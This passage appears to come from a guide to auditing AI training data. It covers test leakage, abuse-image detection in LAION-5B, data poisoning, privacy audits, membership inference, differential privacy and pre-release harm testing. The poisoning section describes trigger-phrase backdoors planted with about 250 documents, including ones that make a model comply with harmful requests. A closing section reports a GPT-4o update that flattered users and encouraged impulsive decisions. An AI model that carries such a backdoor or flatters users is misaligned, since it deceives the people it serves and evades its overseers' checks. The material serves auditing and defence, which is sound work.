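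Reproducing a fix down to the line numbers is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material, because they could hardly have guessed that detail. It is weaker evidence of how much the leak raised their scores. OpenAI says that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it, and that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning referred to the program's public release notes, which describe a feature that the hidden tests required. A human programmer might know the same release notes, so not all such knowledge comes from a leak of the test.

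An outsider can measure how much leaked test questions raise a model's score by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty, keeping them private and comparing the model's results on both sets. A model that scores 80% on the public test and 60% on the new one has probably benefited from a leak, although the new questions may be harder. Testing a few older models on both sets, especially models trained before the public test existed, would help to separate these explanations.

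### Unlawful content

In many countries, people checking a dataset for images of child sexual abuse cannot lawfully look at those images. Child protection organisations therefore keep lists of digital fingerprints of known images, which a developer can compare with its own files without opening them. Ordinary fingerprints match only identical files, so many checkers also use perceptual fingerprints, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which still match after someone has resized or slightly altered an image.

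LAION had filtered LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material before releasing it. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known abuse images in the dataset, as well as new ones that outside organisations later verified. Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group with no connection to LAION. According to the AI Incident Database, he used LAION's own estimates of which images were unsafe to narrow the search. He then compared the remaining images with fingerprint lists, searched for images that resembled the matches, and used image classification software. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never viewed the abuse images, and a Canadian child protection centre confirmed matches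 where it could.

Thiel identified 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, according to 404 Media. The validated images made up about one in every 5.8 million in the dataset. A random sample would have needed about 17 million images for a 95% chance of including at least one of them, so both the fingerprint lists and narrowing the search were essential.

LAION (2024) withdrew the dataset as soon as it learned of the findings, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It compared the dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints from two child protection organisations and a further list from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links, many of which were probably dead. LAION concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough and urged other developers to use fingerprint lists. It had a partnership with one of the organisations before the Stanford report,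 so it could perhaps have made this comparison earlier.

LAION complained that it heard about the findings from journalists one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let LAION withdraw the dataset sooner. A researcher who finds something this serious should first tell the people who can remove it, and give them a short deadline so that they can't bury the report.

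Cleaning a public dataset doesn't clean the copies that people have already downloaded or the models that they have trained on it. LAION offered a partial solution, which is that anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete any links that the new one lacks. Because LAION removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, the comparison doesn't reveal the few that led to abuse images.

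The method works only for material that somebody has already found and listed. No organisation keeps fingerprints of stolen patient photographs, so the search that removed the abuse images would not have found Lapine's. Auditors have to search for private material by type. Auditors of CommonPool, another public set of web images, found identity documents this way.

An internal check can find a large amount of harmful material in a dataset, but outsiders may not learn all they could from it. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes how Amazon compared its training data with a database of known abuse images in 2025. Amazon removed the matches before training its models and sent hundreds of thousands of reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. Other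 large developers, including Google and OpenAI, also scan their data, but NCMEC said that these developers had together sent only a handful of reports.

Amazon acted before training, so its check was better timed than the one that exposed LAION-5B. But the company told NCMEC almost nothing about where the images had come from. Its spokesperson said the data came from outside sources and Amazon lacked the details an investigator would need. A director at NCMEC said nothing could be done with the reports. Police couldn't look for the people who had shared the images, and NCMEC couldn't ask websites to take them down. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon's reply that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these details would be missing. The warning doesn't explain why a company would collect web data without recording the addresses. A provenance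 check would have caught that omission.

The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of abuse images. Amazon deliberately set its software to flag doubtful matches, and said that a high percentage were false. Even an accurate tool produces many false alarms when almost everything it examines is innocent. Software that wrongly flags one image in 100,000 would raise 50,000 false alarms among five billion images. If the dataset contained 1,000 real abuse images, about 98% of the alarms would be wrong. Amazon's cautious setting made sense for deciding what to delete, because a developer loses almost nothing by deleting a harmless picture, but much less sense for deciding what to report to an organisation with limited staff.

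A developer that reports what it found in its data should say how it searched, what kind of material it was looking for and how often its tool is wrong. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how outsiders misunderstood Amazon's reports for six months. NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which Amazon ticked for 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Journalists and politicians took these as evidence of a flood of AI-generated images, but Amazon later said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. According to Pfefferkorn, NCMEC learned about the false alarms only about a week before Bloomberg published its story.

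### Planted data

Someone may put documents on the web in the hope that a developer will train a model on them. This is called data poisoning, and one aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a secret word or phrase. Ordinary tests will usually miss the backdoor because testers don't know the word or phrase.

An attacker can sometimes corrupt a large language model with as few planted documents as a small one. Many researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models of four sizes from scratch, planting 100, 250 or 500 documents in the data. The documents were meant to teach a model to write gibberish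 after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the ordinary documents had been as long as the planted ones, a checker would have had to read about 1.9 million documents chosen at random to have a 95% chance of seeing a planted one, and would then have had to recognise it.

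The experiment was limited to models of up to 13 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones, and to a backdoor that produced gibberish, which does less damage than, say, leaking a customer's files. The researchers got a similar result when they planted data during fine-tuning to make a model comply with harmful requests after seeing the trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but developers shouldn't rely on this because the speed varied for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

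Insiders have the best chance of finding planted data, mostly because they can control where data comes from. They can more closely check sources that anyone can edit, look for strange phrases that recur across many unrelated documents, and record a fingerprint of each file when they first collect it. LAION's dataset consists of web addresses, so an attacker could buy an expired address and put a different image there. In 2023, LAION calculated fingerprints for its images so that users could detect such a swap, and it later used the same fingerprints to find the abuse images.

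Even an insider with access to every file can miss harmful training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed that data that made a small model behave badly passed an automated screen. Checking each dataset separately isn't enough either. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that examples with little effect on their own could create a backdoor in small models once clean data was added. A vendor's dataset could therefore pass inspection and still cause problems in the final mixture, so somebody should check the mixture too.

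Removing suspicious examples from a dataset may not remove the behaviour from the trained model. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied examples that one model had written to train another. For some unwanted behaviours, removing certain examples didn't help, but having a different model write the answers did. After any filtering, a developer needs to test the trained model as well as the data. An outsider with access only to the model can also test it, but is very unlikely to find a backdoor whose trigger could be any phrase.

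### Estimating what two reviews missed

When an internal team and an outside auditor check the same dataset, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate roughly how many faults both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. Suppose the internal team finds 60 faults and the auditor finds 40, of which 24 are also on the team's list. The auditor found 24 of the team's 60 faults, or 40%. If the auditor also found 40% of the faults the team missed, then the 40 faults it found are 40% of the total, and the total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. The two lists together contain 76 different faults, so about 24 remain undetected.

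This method works only if the reviews are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is no more or less likely to find a fault the first reviewer found than any other. Reviews rarely are, because some faults are easier to spot than others. Suppose there are 100 faults, half of them easy to spot and half hard. Each reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so each finds 50. They will have about 41 in common, nearly all easy, and the formula gives a total of 61. Together they have found 59, so they would conclude that only two remain when 41 do.

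Blind spots that the internal team and the auditor share completely are worse. If both think of medical records as hospital letters, the dataset could contain a thousand patient photographs without changing any number in the calculation.

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture by having several people inspect the same document for defects. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (2000), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, compared the method's estimates with the actual number of defects. With too few inspectors, none of the versions they tested was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. They recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. The method needs at least two reviews, and with only two it is safer to treat the estimate as a lower limit on the number of defects that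 remain.

LAION's clean-up figures allow a rough estimate. The Canadian centre's list matched 1,129 links in the dataset, Thiel's matched 1,714 and a third matched only 18. These add up to 2,861, but LAION counted 2,236 different links, so about 625 matches must have been repeats. If nearly all of them were shared by the two longer lists, the formula gives 1,129 × 1,714 / 625, or about 3,100 links, some 860 more than LAION removed. The true figure is probably higher because the two lists were far from independent. Thiel had used the Canadian centre's information, and his team sent the centre its findings. LAION's description of 2,236 as an upper bound can only apply to material that the organisations already knew about.

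Two reviews can also share a blind spot because of how a company organises them. When OpenAI gave up on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, which it later audited as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Of these, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

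Both reviews looked only at the flagged tasks, so neither could find faults in the other 445. If 10% of those were broken, comparing the two lists would miss about 44 broken tasks. The pass rate gives some reason to suspect weak tests in particular. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% were broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Leaked answers and lucky guesses could explain some of those passes, but so could tests that accept incomplete fixes. The engineers could have checked for such faults with little extra work by reviewing 100 random unflagged tasks.

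To get a useful estimate, a company should not show the auditor its own list of faults until the auditor has finished. An auditor who has seen the list will confirm much of it, which increases the overlap and makes the dataset look cleaner than it is. The opposite error occurs if the team checks one half of the data and the auditor checks the other, because they will have no faults in common and the formula will give an infinite total.

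The company can also plant faults in the dataset and count how many each reviewer finds. If an auditor finds 40 of 50 invented hospital letters, or 80%, and also finds 80 real ones, the dataset probably contains about 100 real ones. Someone who did not write the filter should invent the letters and add a few invented forum posts and photographs, because success in finding letters does not show how well the auditor finds other material.

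## Checking for privacy problems

A dataset can have accurate labels and good coverage and still contain letters that the company had no right to collect. Finding them in the dataset is only part of a privacy check, because the same letter can cause trouble again later. A crawler might copy it from a badly secured hospital website, a model might memorise it, a chatbot might recite it to a stranger, and a backup might keep it for years after the company deletes the original. Staff and outsiders can look for different things at each stage:

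| Stage | What could go wrong | Internal check | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The crawler copies hospital letters | Keep a data map, carry out an impact assessment, filter what comes in | Search the dataset |
| Training | The model memorises a letter | Remove duplicates, plant invented records and test for them | Test the model for memorised text |
| Use | The chatbot reveals a letter, or an employee reads users' chats out of curiosity | Filter answers, review access logs | Try to extract personal data; regulators can inspect the logs |
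| Deletion | A copy remains in a backup or in the model | Look for the oldest record in every database | Follow a test account's data; regulators can inspect deletion records |

A data map lists the personal data a company holds, where it came from, why the company needs it, and which systems and outside firms receive it. Unlike the provenance log for a training set, it also has to cover users' chats, backups and contractors. An internal auditor can test the map by following one real record through the company and noting any copies the map leaves out.

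An impact assessment is a written analysis of how a planned use of personal data could affect the people concerned. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, require one before a company uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Staff describe the plan, ask whether they could manage with less personal data, list the risks and choose safeguards. The first thing to check is the assessment's date, because one written after training began can't have influenced what data the company collected.

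Filters look for patterns such as card numbers, email addresses and names. They are much better at finding a card number than a forum post about someone's illness. Staff should read samples of both what the filters removed and what they let through.

An auditor could check access logs by picking 50 occasions when an employee opened a user's chat and asking for the reason each time. If a company promises to delete chats after 30 days, the auditor could also check that no database contains a chat older than that. Neither check covers the model, which may still retain information from a deleted letter.

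### A regulator's audit of recruitment software

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, looked at how well companies do this work. Between August 2023 and May 2024 it audited firms that make or supply AI tools for recruiters, with the firms' agreement. The tools searched for candidates, scored applications, or assessed people through games or interviews. The auditors read policies and design documents, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and covered the same subjects at each firm. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports the results without naming the firms.

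Most firms had completed an impact assessment before using their tool on real people, but some had written theirs afterwards or just before the auditors arrived. Many lacked a detailed map of where data went or didn't discuss using less of it. One firm that made assessment games hadn't reviewed its impact assessments since 2019, despite several big changes to the tool. It had left questions unfinished and listed risks to the company instead of risks to candidates.

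Another firm built a database of potential candidates from networking sites and data vendors, and said in its privacy policy that it kept profiles for one year. But the year started again whenever the firm updated a profile, so it kept most of them indefinitely. A quick retention check would probably miss this, because every profile would have a recent date. The auditor needs the date when the firm first collected each profile.

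Some firms recorded every time someone viewed, changed or deleted personal data, but did not meaningfully review the records. One firm's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies for details, but those policies referred candidates back to the firm's policy.

The ICO made 296 recommendations, and the firms accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. The ICO later returned to some firms where serious risks remained, and confirmed that they had done work towards making the changes. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the problems were fixed. The audits were voluntary, so a firm with a lot to hide could decline, and the ICO may have seen better firms than average. The auditors worked from documents and interviews, so they could also have missed a fault that nobody had written down or mentioned.

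The tools in the audit were supposed to support human recruiters, not replace them, but an audit of the toolmakers alone could hardly show whether employers used them that way. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO then spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were probably letting software make decisions without meaningful human involvement, which the law allows only with extra safeguards that they seemed to lack. Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) adds that many employers didn't realise they were doing this.

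The follow-up looked at employers instead of toolmakers, and the ICO points out that it was not an audit, so it doesn't show whether the firms in the first exercise kept their promises. The ICO published draft guidance alongside it on 31 March 2026. This guidance will feed into a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026).

### The CommonPool audit

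An outsider with access to the data can find things that a company's paperwork leaves out. In April 2023, researchers released CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images for training AI models. Like LAION-5B, it consists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images separately. The addresses come from copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022. By the time *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reported what CommonPool contained, people had downloaded it and its smaller companion datasets more than two million times.

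The researchers examined a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million items. That was too much to read, so they narrowed it down in stages. Software first extracted text from the images. Presidio, a Microsoft tool, then flagged text that looked like names, addresses or identity numbers, and keyword searches found terms such as "curriculum vitae" and the names of religions. The researchers checked the flagged items by hand before counting them, because Presidio often flagged random digits as account numbers. They also checked which websites the images came from. About 21% of the images were no longer available by April 2025, but their captions were still in the dataset.

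The search turned up credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. It also found 142 items that linked someone's full name to their race, religion or sexual orientation. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. About 102,000 images carried location tags, and the researchers re-examined 5,000 of these and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. A developer who trained a model on CommonPool would struggle to defend a claim that the training data contained no medical records.

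The most careful count was of CVs and cover letters. Of 3,634 images that matched the search terms and still existed, 805 showed legible documents that weren't obviously fake. For 168 of those, the researchers found a public profile or news article that shared at least three details with the document, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. The sample was a random thousandth of the collection, so they estimated that the full collection holds between 136,000 and 200,000 documents that could be matched this way. The true number of CVs must be higher, because the search was mostly limited to English and left out everyone without a public profile.

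CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by detecting faces and blurring them during download. To test the detection, Hong and colleagues ran a different face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It reported faces in 1,445 images where the curators' tool had found none, and 854 of these showed real people. At that rate, the whole collection would contain between 100 million and 119 million such images. Most of the missed faces were small and hard to recognise, but some were clear.

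The result shouldn't have surprised the curators, because in their own comparison their tool had missed almost one face in ten and Rekognition about one in sixteen. These miss rates also mean that the audit must have overlooked some faces that both tools missed.

The rest of the cleaning did less for privacy. The curators removed sexual and toxic material and some duplicates, but they didn't search for identity numbers or email addresses. Blurring a face does little to protect someone if the caption names them, and users can switch the blurring off. People could use an opt-out tool to ask for their images to be removed, but only if they knew the images were in the dataset.

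Hong and colleagues also argue that a company that downloads a dataset and trains a model on it takes on duties under privacy law towards the people in the dataset, even if somebody else collected the data. Under the GDPR, information about an identifiable person is still personal data when it is on a public website, so the company needs a legal basis for using it and must respond when people ask for access or deletion.

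Privacy laws in California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information. But for most web pages, the exemption depends on a reasonable belief that the person concerned made the information public. Hong and colleagues argue that copying billions of pages with a program provides no basis for that belief, because the program can't distinguish a blog post someone chose to publish from a leaked file. The exemption might cover some items, such as news reports, but not the collection as a whole.

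This argument is strongest against a company that keeps a copy of the dataset, because the company then clearly holds copies of people's passports. It could still claim an exception for research, which has conditions. Hong and colleagues' main precedent is European regulators' action against Clearview AI, which scraped photographs to build a face-recognition service, but identifying strangers is a more direct intrusion than training an image generator. The argument is less clear for a company that only uses the finished model, since much may depend on whether the model has stored anything about particular people.

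### Testing what a model has memorised

A basic memorisation test goes like this:

1. Choose some records from the training data, and some similar records that the model never saw.
2. Give the model the beginning of each record and let it continue.
3. Compare the continuation with the real text. Count a match only if it is long and distinctive, because any model can finish "Thank you for attending the clinic".
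4. Try again with different prompts, including ones designed to get around the product's safeguards.
5. Report the success rate for both groups. If the model "reproduces" many records it never saw, the test is measuring stock phrases.

An outsider usually can't do the first step and has to guess what the model might have seen. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) accept a long word-for-word reproduction as good proof that the model was trained on the text, because it would almost never happen by chance. The reproduction doesn't prove where the developer got the text, which could have come from a copy on another website. Failing to extract a text is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, since a better prompt might have worked. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper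 and colleagues (2026) obtained long passages of books from commercial models despite their safeguards.

This test works poorly for short secrets such as a patient number, which a model might partly memorize without ever writing out. An insider can measure partial memorization by planting invented secrets in the data before training. Suppose an engineer picks a nine-digit number at random and puts it in a made-up hospital letter. After training, the engineer calculates the probability the model assigns to that number in the letter and ranks it against the probabilities for other nine-digit numbers. If the model learned nothing about the planted number, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top 1,000 out of a billion is one in a million.

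If there are N possible secrets, the chance of a false alarm from accepting the top k is at most k/N. The engineer needs only a number that was chosen at random, not a second model or knowledge of the other training data. Ranking a billion numbers would be slow, but the engineer can get a good estimate of the rank from a random sample.

An outsider who plans ahead can do this too. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random number to every article it publishes online. The publisher would later need access to the model's probabilities, and the developer's filters might have removed the numbers. The method can't help a patient whose letter has already leaked, because the number has to be added beforehand.

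Removing personal details before training reduces the risk, but Hong and colleagues mention research suggesting that when developers remove some people's details, a model may memorise more of the details that remain. The test is therefore worth repeating after each round of cleaning.

### Membership inference

Membership inference looks for fainter signs that a model trained on a record, even one that it never repeats. The steps are:

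1. Calculate how probable the model finds each word of the record, and take the average.
2. Allow for the fact that some records are easy to predict. The best way is to subtract the score from a reference model, which is a similar model that did not train on the record.
3. Do the same for comparison records that were not in the training data. Set a threshold that few of them exceed, perhaps 1%. This is the false-positive rate.
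4. Flag any suspected record that scores above the threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of genuine training records that the test flags.

Outsiders tend to have trouble with the third step. Suppose a hospital suspects that a company trained a model on its letters from 2022. It needs similar letters that can't have been in the training data, so it uses letters from 2026. But these mention new drugs and new doctors, so they will be less like the training data whether or not that data included the 2022 letters. The test might seem to detect which letters the model was trained on when it is only distinguishing old letters from new ones.

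Some researchers have made the same mistake. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which simple programs outperformed published membership tests without consulting the model, because they could tell the two groups apart from the text alone.

Unpublished drafts from the same period would make a better comparison set, but Zhang and colleagues point out that once a newspaper publishes an article, other websites quote and discuss it. A model could then predict the article's text better than the draft's without having trained on the article itself. Retraining the model without the suspect record would avoid these problems, but an outsider has neither the rest of the training data nor the money. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes auditors as usually having one deployed model and no way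 to train others.

A company accused of using a record in training on the evidence of a membership inference test would have a good defence. Rezaei and Liu (2022) showed in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that these tests often flagged records that closely resembled a training record but had not been used in training. The company could demonstrate this in court to cast doubt on the auditor's claim about the original record.

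Insiders can avoid the problem by preparing the comparison in advance. They write pairs of similar invented letters and flip a coin to decide which letter in each pair to add to the training data. Any consistent difference in how the model responds to the two groups then comes from training, because the choice was random.

Banaei and colleagues used this design with real documents. They repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The model's developer had already published a version trained on the same data without those documents, and this version served as an almost perfect reference model. Their main results concern 4,832 pairs in which neither document had appeared in the model's training before and the inserted one appeared once.

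Even with this reference model, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. At a rate of 0.1% it caught 0.19%, hardly better than guessing. A refined version of the test raised these figures to 8.8% and 2.9%. Most outsiders can use only methods without a reference model, and these never caught more than 1.6% at the 1% rate.

A test with those rates would be almost useless for searching a large collection. If 2,000 documents out of a million were in the training data, the basic test would correctly flag about 76 and wrongly flag nearly 10,000.

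The experiment also showed that an outsider without matched documents could be badly misled. Training on some scientific papers made the model more familiar with other papers outside its training data. This effect was nearly twice as large as the additional effect of training on a particular paper. An assessor who compared a suspect paper with encyclopaedia articles, for example, could easily conclude that the model had been trained on that paper when it had only been trained on other scientific papers.

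Repetition makes detection much easier, which is a good privacy reason to remove duplicates. For scientific papers, the test detected about 6% after the model had trained on them once, 41% after four times and 79% after eight, although the figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs each. Testing a group of documents together also helps. With the near-perfect reference, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training on the group. With an earlier published version of the model as the reference, it took 87. So a hospital with hundreds of letters is more likely than a single patient to be able to show that the model trained on its data, provided it can find matching letters that the developer didn't use.

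This was one fairly small model, and larger ones may behave differently. But the weak results for single documents fit those in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), for which the researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models. They measured how often a test scores a training record higher than a record from outside the training data, which guessing would do 50% of the time. For models of up to a billion parameters under typical training conditions, the figure stayed below 70%. It didn't rise steadily with model size, and was about 55% for the largest model.

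Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easy a record was to detect and how easy it was to extract. An assessor who cares about both risks should run both kinds of test.

A document that appears once in the training data leaves very little trace in the model. This is fairly good news for patients, but it makes it hard for an auditor to check whether the data contained medical records, because a negative result is almost no evidence that they were absent.

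### Auditing a claim of differential privacy

Instead of relying on such tests, some developers use differential privacy, which mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any one record can change the trained model. They usually achieve this by capping the influence of each training example and adding random noise at every training step. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of Google's Gemma language model trained with differential privacy.

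Two numbers describe the guarantee. Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting more. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. Together they restrict every possible membership test, however clever:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

*A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) gives the simpler form without delta. If a developer claims an epsilon of 2 and a negligible delta, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can detect at most 0.74% of the training records, since e² is about 7.4.

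An auditor can check a developer's claimed epsilon by planting records and trying to detect them. If the test catches 10% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio of the two rates is 100. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so epsilon must be at least about 4.6, and the developer's claim is wrong if it is lower.

The auditor has to allow for sampling error, which is large when false positives are so rare. Suppose the auditor planted 1,000 records, held back another 1,000, and set the threshold beforehand using separate records. A false-positive rate of 0.1% then means the test wrongly flagged one record. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.56%, and the true detection rate as low as 8.2%. Those figures support an epsilon of only about 2.7, which would still disprove a claim of 2 but not a claim of 3.

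The audit can disprove a privacy guarantee but can't confirm it, because a test that finds no problem may be a poor test. To confirm the guarantee, someone has to check the mathematics and the training code, including whether the noise was random and whether the engineers kept it on for the whole run. The developer's staff can do this, and so can an outsider with access to the code and training records.

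The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If it covers single documents and a patient's details appear in ten of them, an epsilon of 2 for each document becomes 20 for the patient. This gives the patient no useful protection, since e²⁰ is nearly 500 million. Differential privacy also does not make it lawful to collect the letters in the first place.

### When a check exposes personal data

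Anyone who searches a dataset for passports ends up with a collection of them, which Hong and colleagues kept on a secure server. They also had to look people up online to confirm that the CVs were real. This made their estimate more reliable, but it meant identifying people who had never heard of the study. Because the data came from the web, their university didn't class the work as research on human subjects, but they still took precautions.

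Tools built to protect people can also expose them. CommonPool's curators published the position of each detected face so that software could blur it, but anyone can use the same positions to extract the faces. LAION-5B's developers pointed people to a search tool for finding their own pictures, but people could also use it to find someone else's.

Membership tests have a similar drawback. To test whether a model was trained on a patient's letter, the assessor has to give the letter to the model. If the developer stores the test question and later trains on it, the test could add the letter to the training data. The assessor should use a copy of the model that keeps no logs, or get a written promise that the developer will delete the test questions and not train on them.

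Checks for bias can even create sensitive data. Several of the recruitment firms in the ICO's audit guessed candidates' ethnicity and gender, often from their names, to see whether their tools treated groups equally. The ICO found that these guesses weren't accurate enough for the purpose, and that the firms often had no legal basis for making them. Candidates often didn't know that firms were guessing these details. Some firms already used a better method, an optional survey whose answers are used only to test for bias. Some people may decline to answer, so the firm has to allow for the possibility that those who answer aren't typical of all candidates.

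An assessor working for a company should have written instructions that specify which data to use, for what purpose and when to delete it. If the work is risky enough, it needs its own impact assessment. Uninvited researchers need their own legal basis. The GDPR makes some allowances for research but requires safeguards, such as collecting no more data than the study needs.

The simplest technical safeguard is to use invented records wherever they are adequate, as in the planting tests. When the assessor needs real data, the secure arrangements for outside access described earlier can keep it on the company's machines. Replacing names with codes helps a little, but data that someone could still trace to a person remains personal data under the GDPR. The company's data map should include the assessor's own files. Otherwise, they may remain long after the company has deleted the originals.

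Publishing the results is risky too, because an example that convinces readers may also help them identify the person in it. Hong and colleagues redacted images, rewrote captions and deliberately added false details, then checked that a search for the new text didn't bring up the original. Readers can't verify examples altered in this way, but a second assessor could inspect the originals under the same restrictions and confirm that the published versions are fair.

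## Identifying potential harms before release

A model can learn from accurate, lawfully collected records and still give advice that hurts someone. To look for such harms before release, a developer and its outside assessors can work through five steps:

1. Describe the system, the people who will use it and anyone else it could affect. Include what the system can do as well as what it can say, such as opening files or sending emails.
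2. List the ways it could fail and the ways someone could misuse it.
3. Rank these by severity and likelihood.
4. Choose a test for each harm near the top of the ranking.
5. Before running the tests, write down the results that would delay the release.

The second step is the hardest because a team can only list the harms it thinks of, so a standard set of categories helps. Brundage and colleagues use four: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an agent that pursues the wrong goal and damages its user's property; failures of information security, such as theft of users' data; and social effects, such as addiction to a chatbot. In each category, they want auditors to check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

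Their summary of these categories doesn't mention discrimination. A team could count it as a kind of unintended behaviour, but might then measure only the average error rate. Suppose 95% of a system's users get a wrong answer 0.5% of the time, and the other 5% get one 10% of the time. The average is 0.975%, so the system would pass a test with a limit of 1%. It is safer to give discrimination its own category.

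### A chatbot for benefits advice

Suppose a city council wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about welfare benefits. About 200,000 people a year will use it, and once they log in, it can read their case files. Its mistakes could also affect people who never use it, such as claimants' children and the staff who handle appeals. The project team asks colleagues and a few outsiders for ideas, and picks four harms to test for:

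| Possible harm | Category | Who is better placed to notice it | Test | Result that would delay release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It tells people who qualify for a benefit that they don't | Unintended behaviour | Outsiders, especially welfare advisers | 1,000 invented cases, with answers agreed by two advisers | More than 10 wrong refusals |
| A fraudster tricks it into revealing a claimant's bank details | Misuse and information security | Insiders, who know what it can open | Security specialists attack a copy that holds invented claimants | Any successful attack |
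| It gives worse advice in Somali than in English | Discrimination | Outsiders who speak Somali | The same 1,000 cases in Somali | More than 10 wrong refusals in either language |
| It keeps discussing forms with someone who is thinking of suicide | Social effects | Outsiders, especially crisis counsellors | 300 messages written by counsellors | Any failure to offer human help |

The engineers know that the chatbot can read case files, which an outsider typing in questions might never discover. They are less likely to know that someone's benefits can change when an adult child moves back home. Counsellors know that people in despair often only hint at it, for example by saying that a form won't matter after Friday.

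Many organisations rank harms by scoring severity and likelihood from one to five and multiplying the scores. A rare death can then score the same as a frequent nuisance, because five times one equals one times five. Likelihood is also mostly guesswork before release, and a team with a launch date has a reason to guess low. The council would do better to rank by severity first and test for anything that could kill someone, even if it seems unlikely. Likelihood can then help decide how many tests to run.

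The limits in the last column are useful only if the tests are large enough. Suppose the council ran 100 cases instead of 1,000 and allowed one wrong refusal. A chatbot that wrongly refused 2% of people, twice the intended limit, would pass about 40% of the time. With 1,000 cases and a limit of ten, it would pass about 1% of the time. An error rate isn't much use for bank details, because a fraudster who finds one attack that works can repeat it on everybody.

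### Good scores and doubtful testers

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, shows why the fifth step matters. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI published an account of what went wrong with the update. Its automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't specifically report flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. It released the update because the test and trial results were favourable, despite the testers' vague concern.

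The trial was misleading about this harm because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The same preference for pleasant answers could therefore have affected both the training and the trial.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements looked good. That leaves open how strong a tester's doubts must be to block a launch. The council could settle this beforehand. For instance, it could agree that if two testers independently feel uneasy, the launch waits a week while someone designs a test for their concerns.

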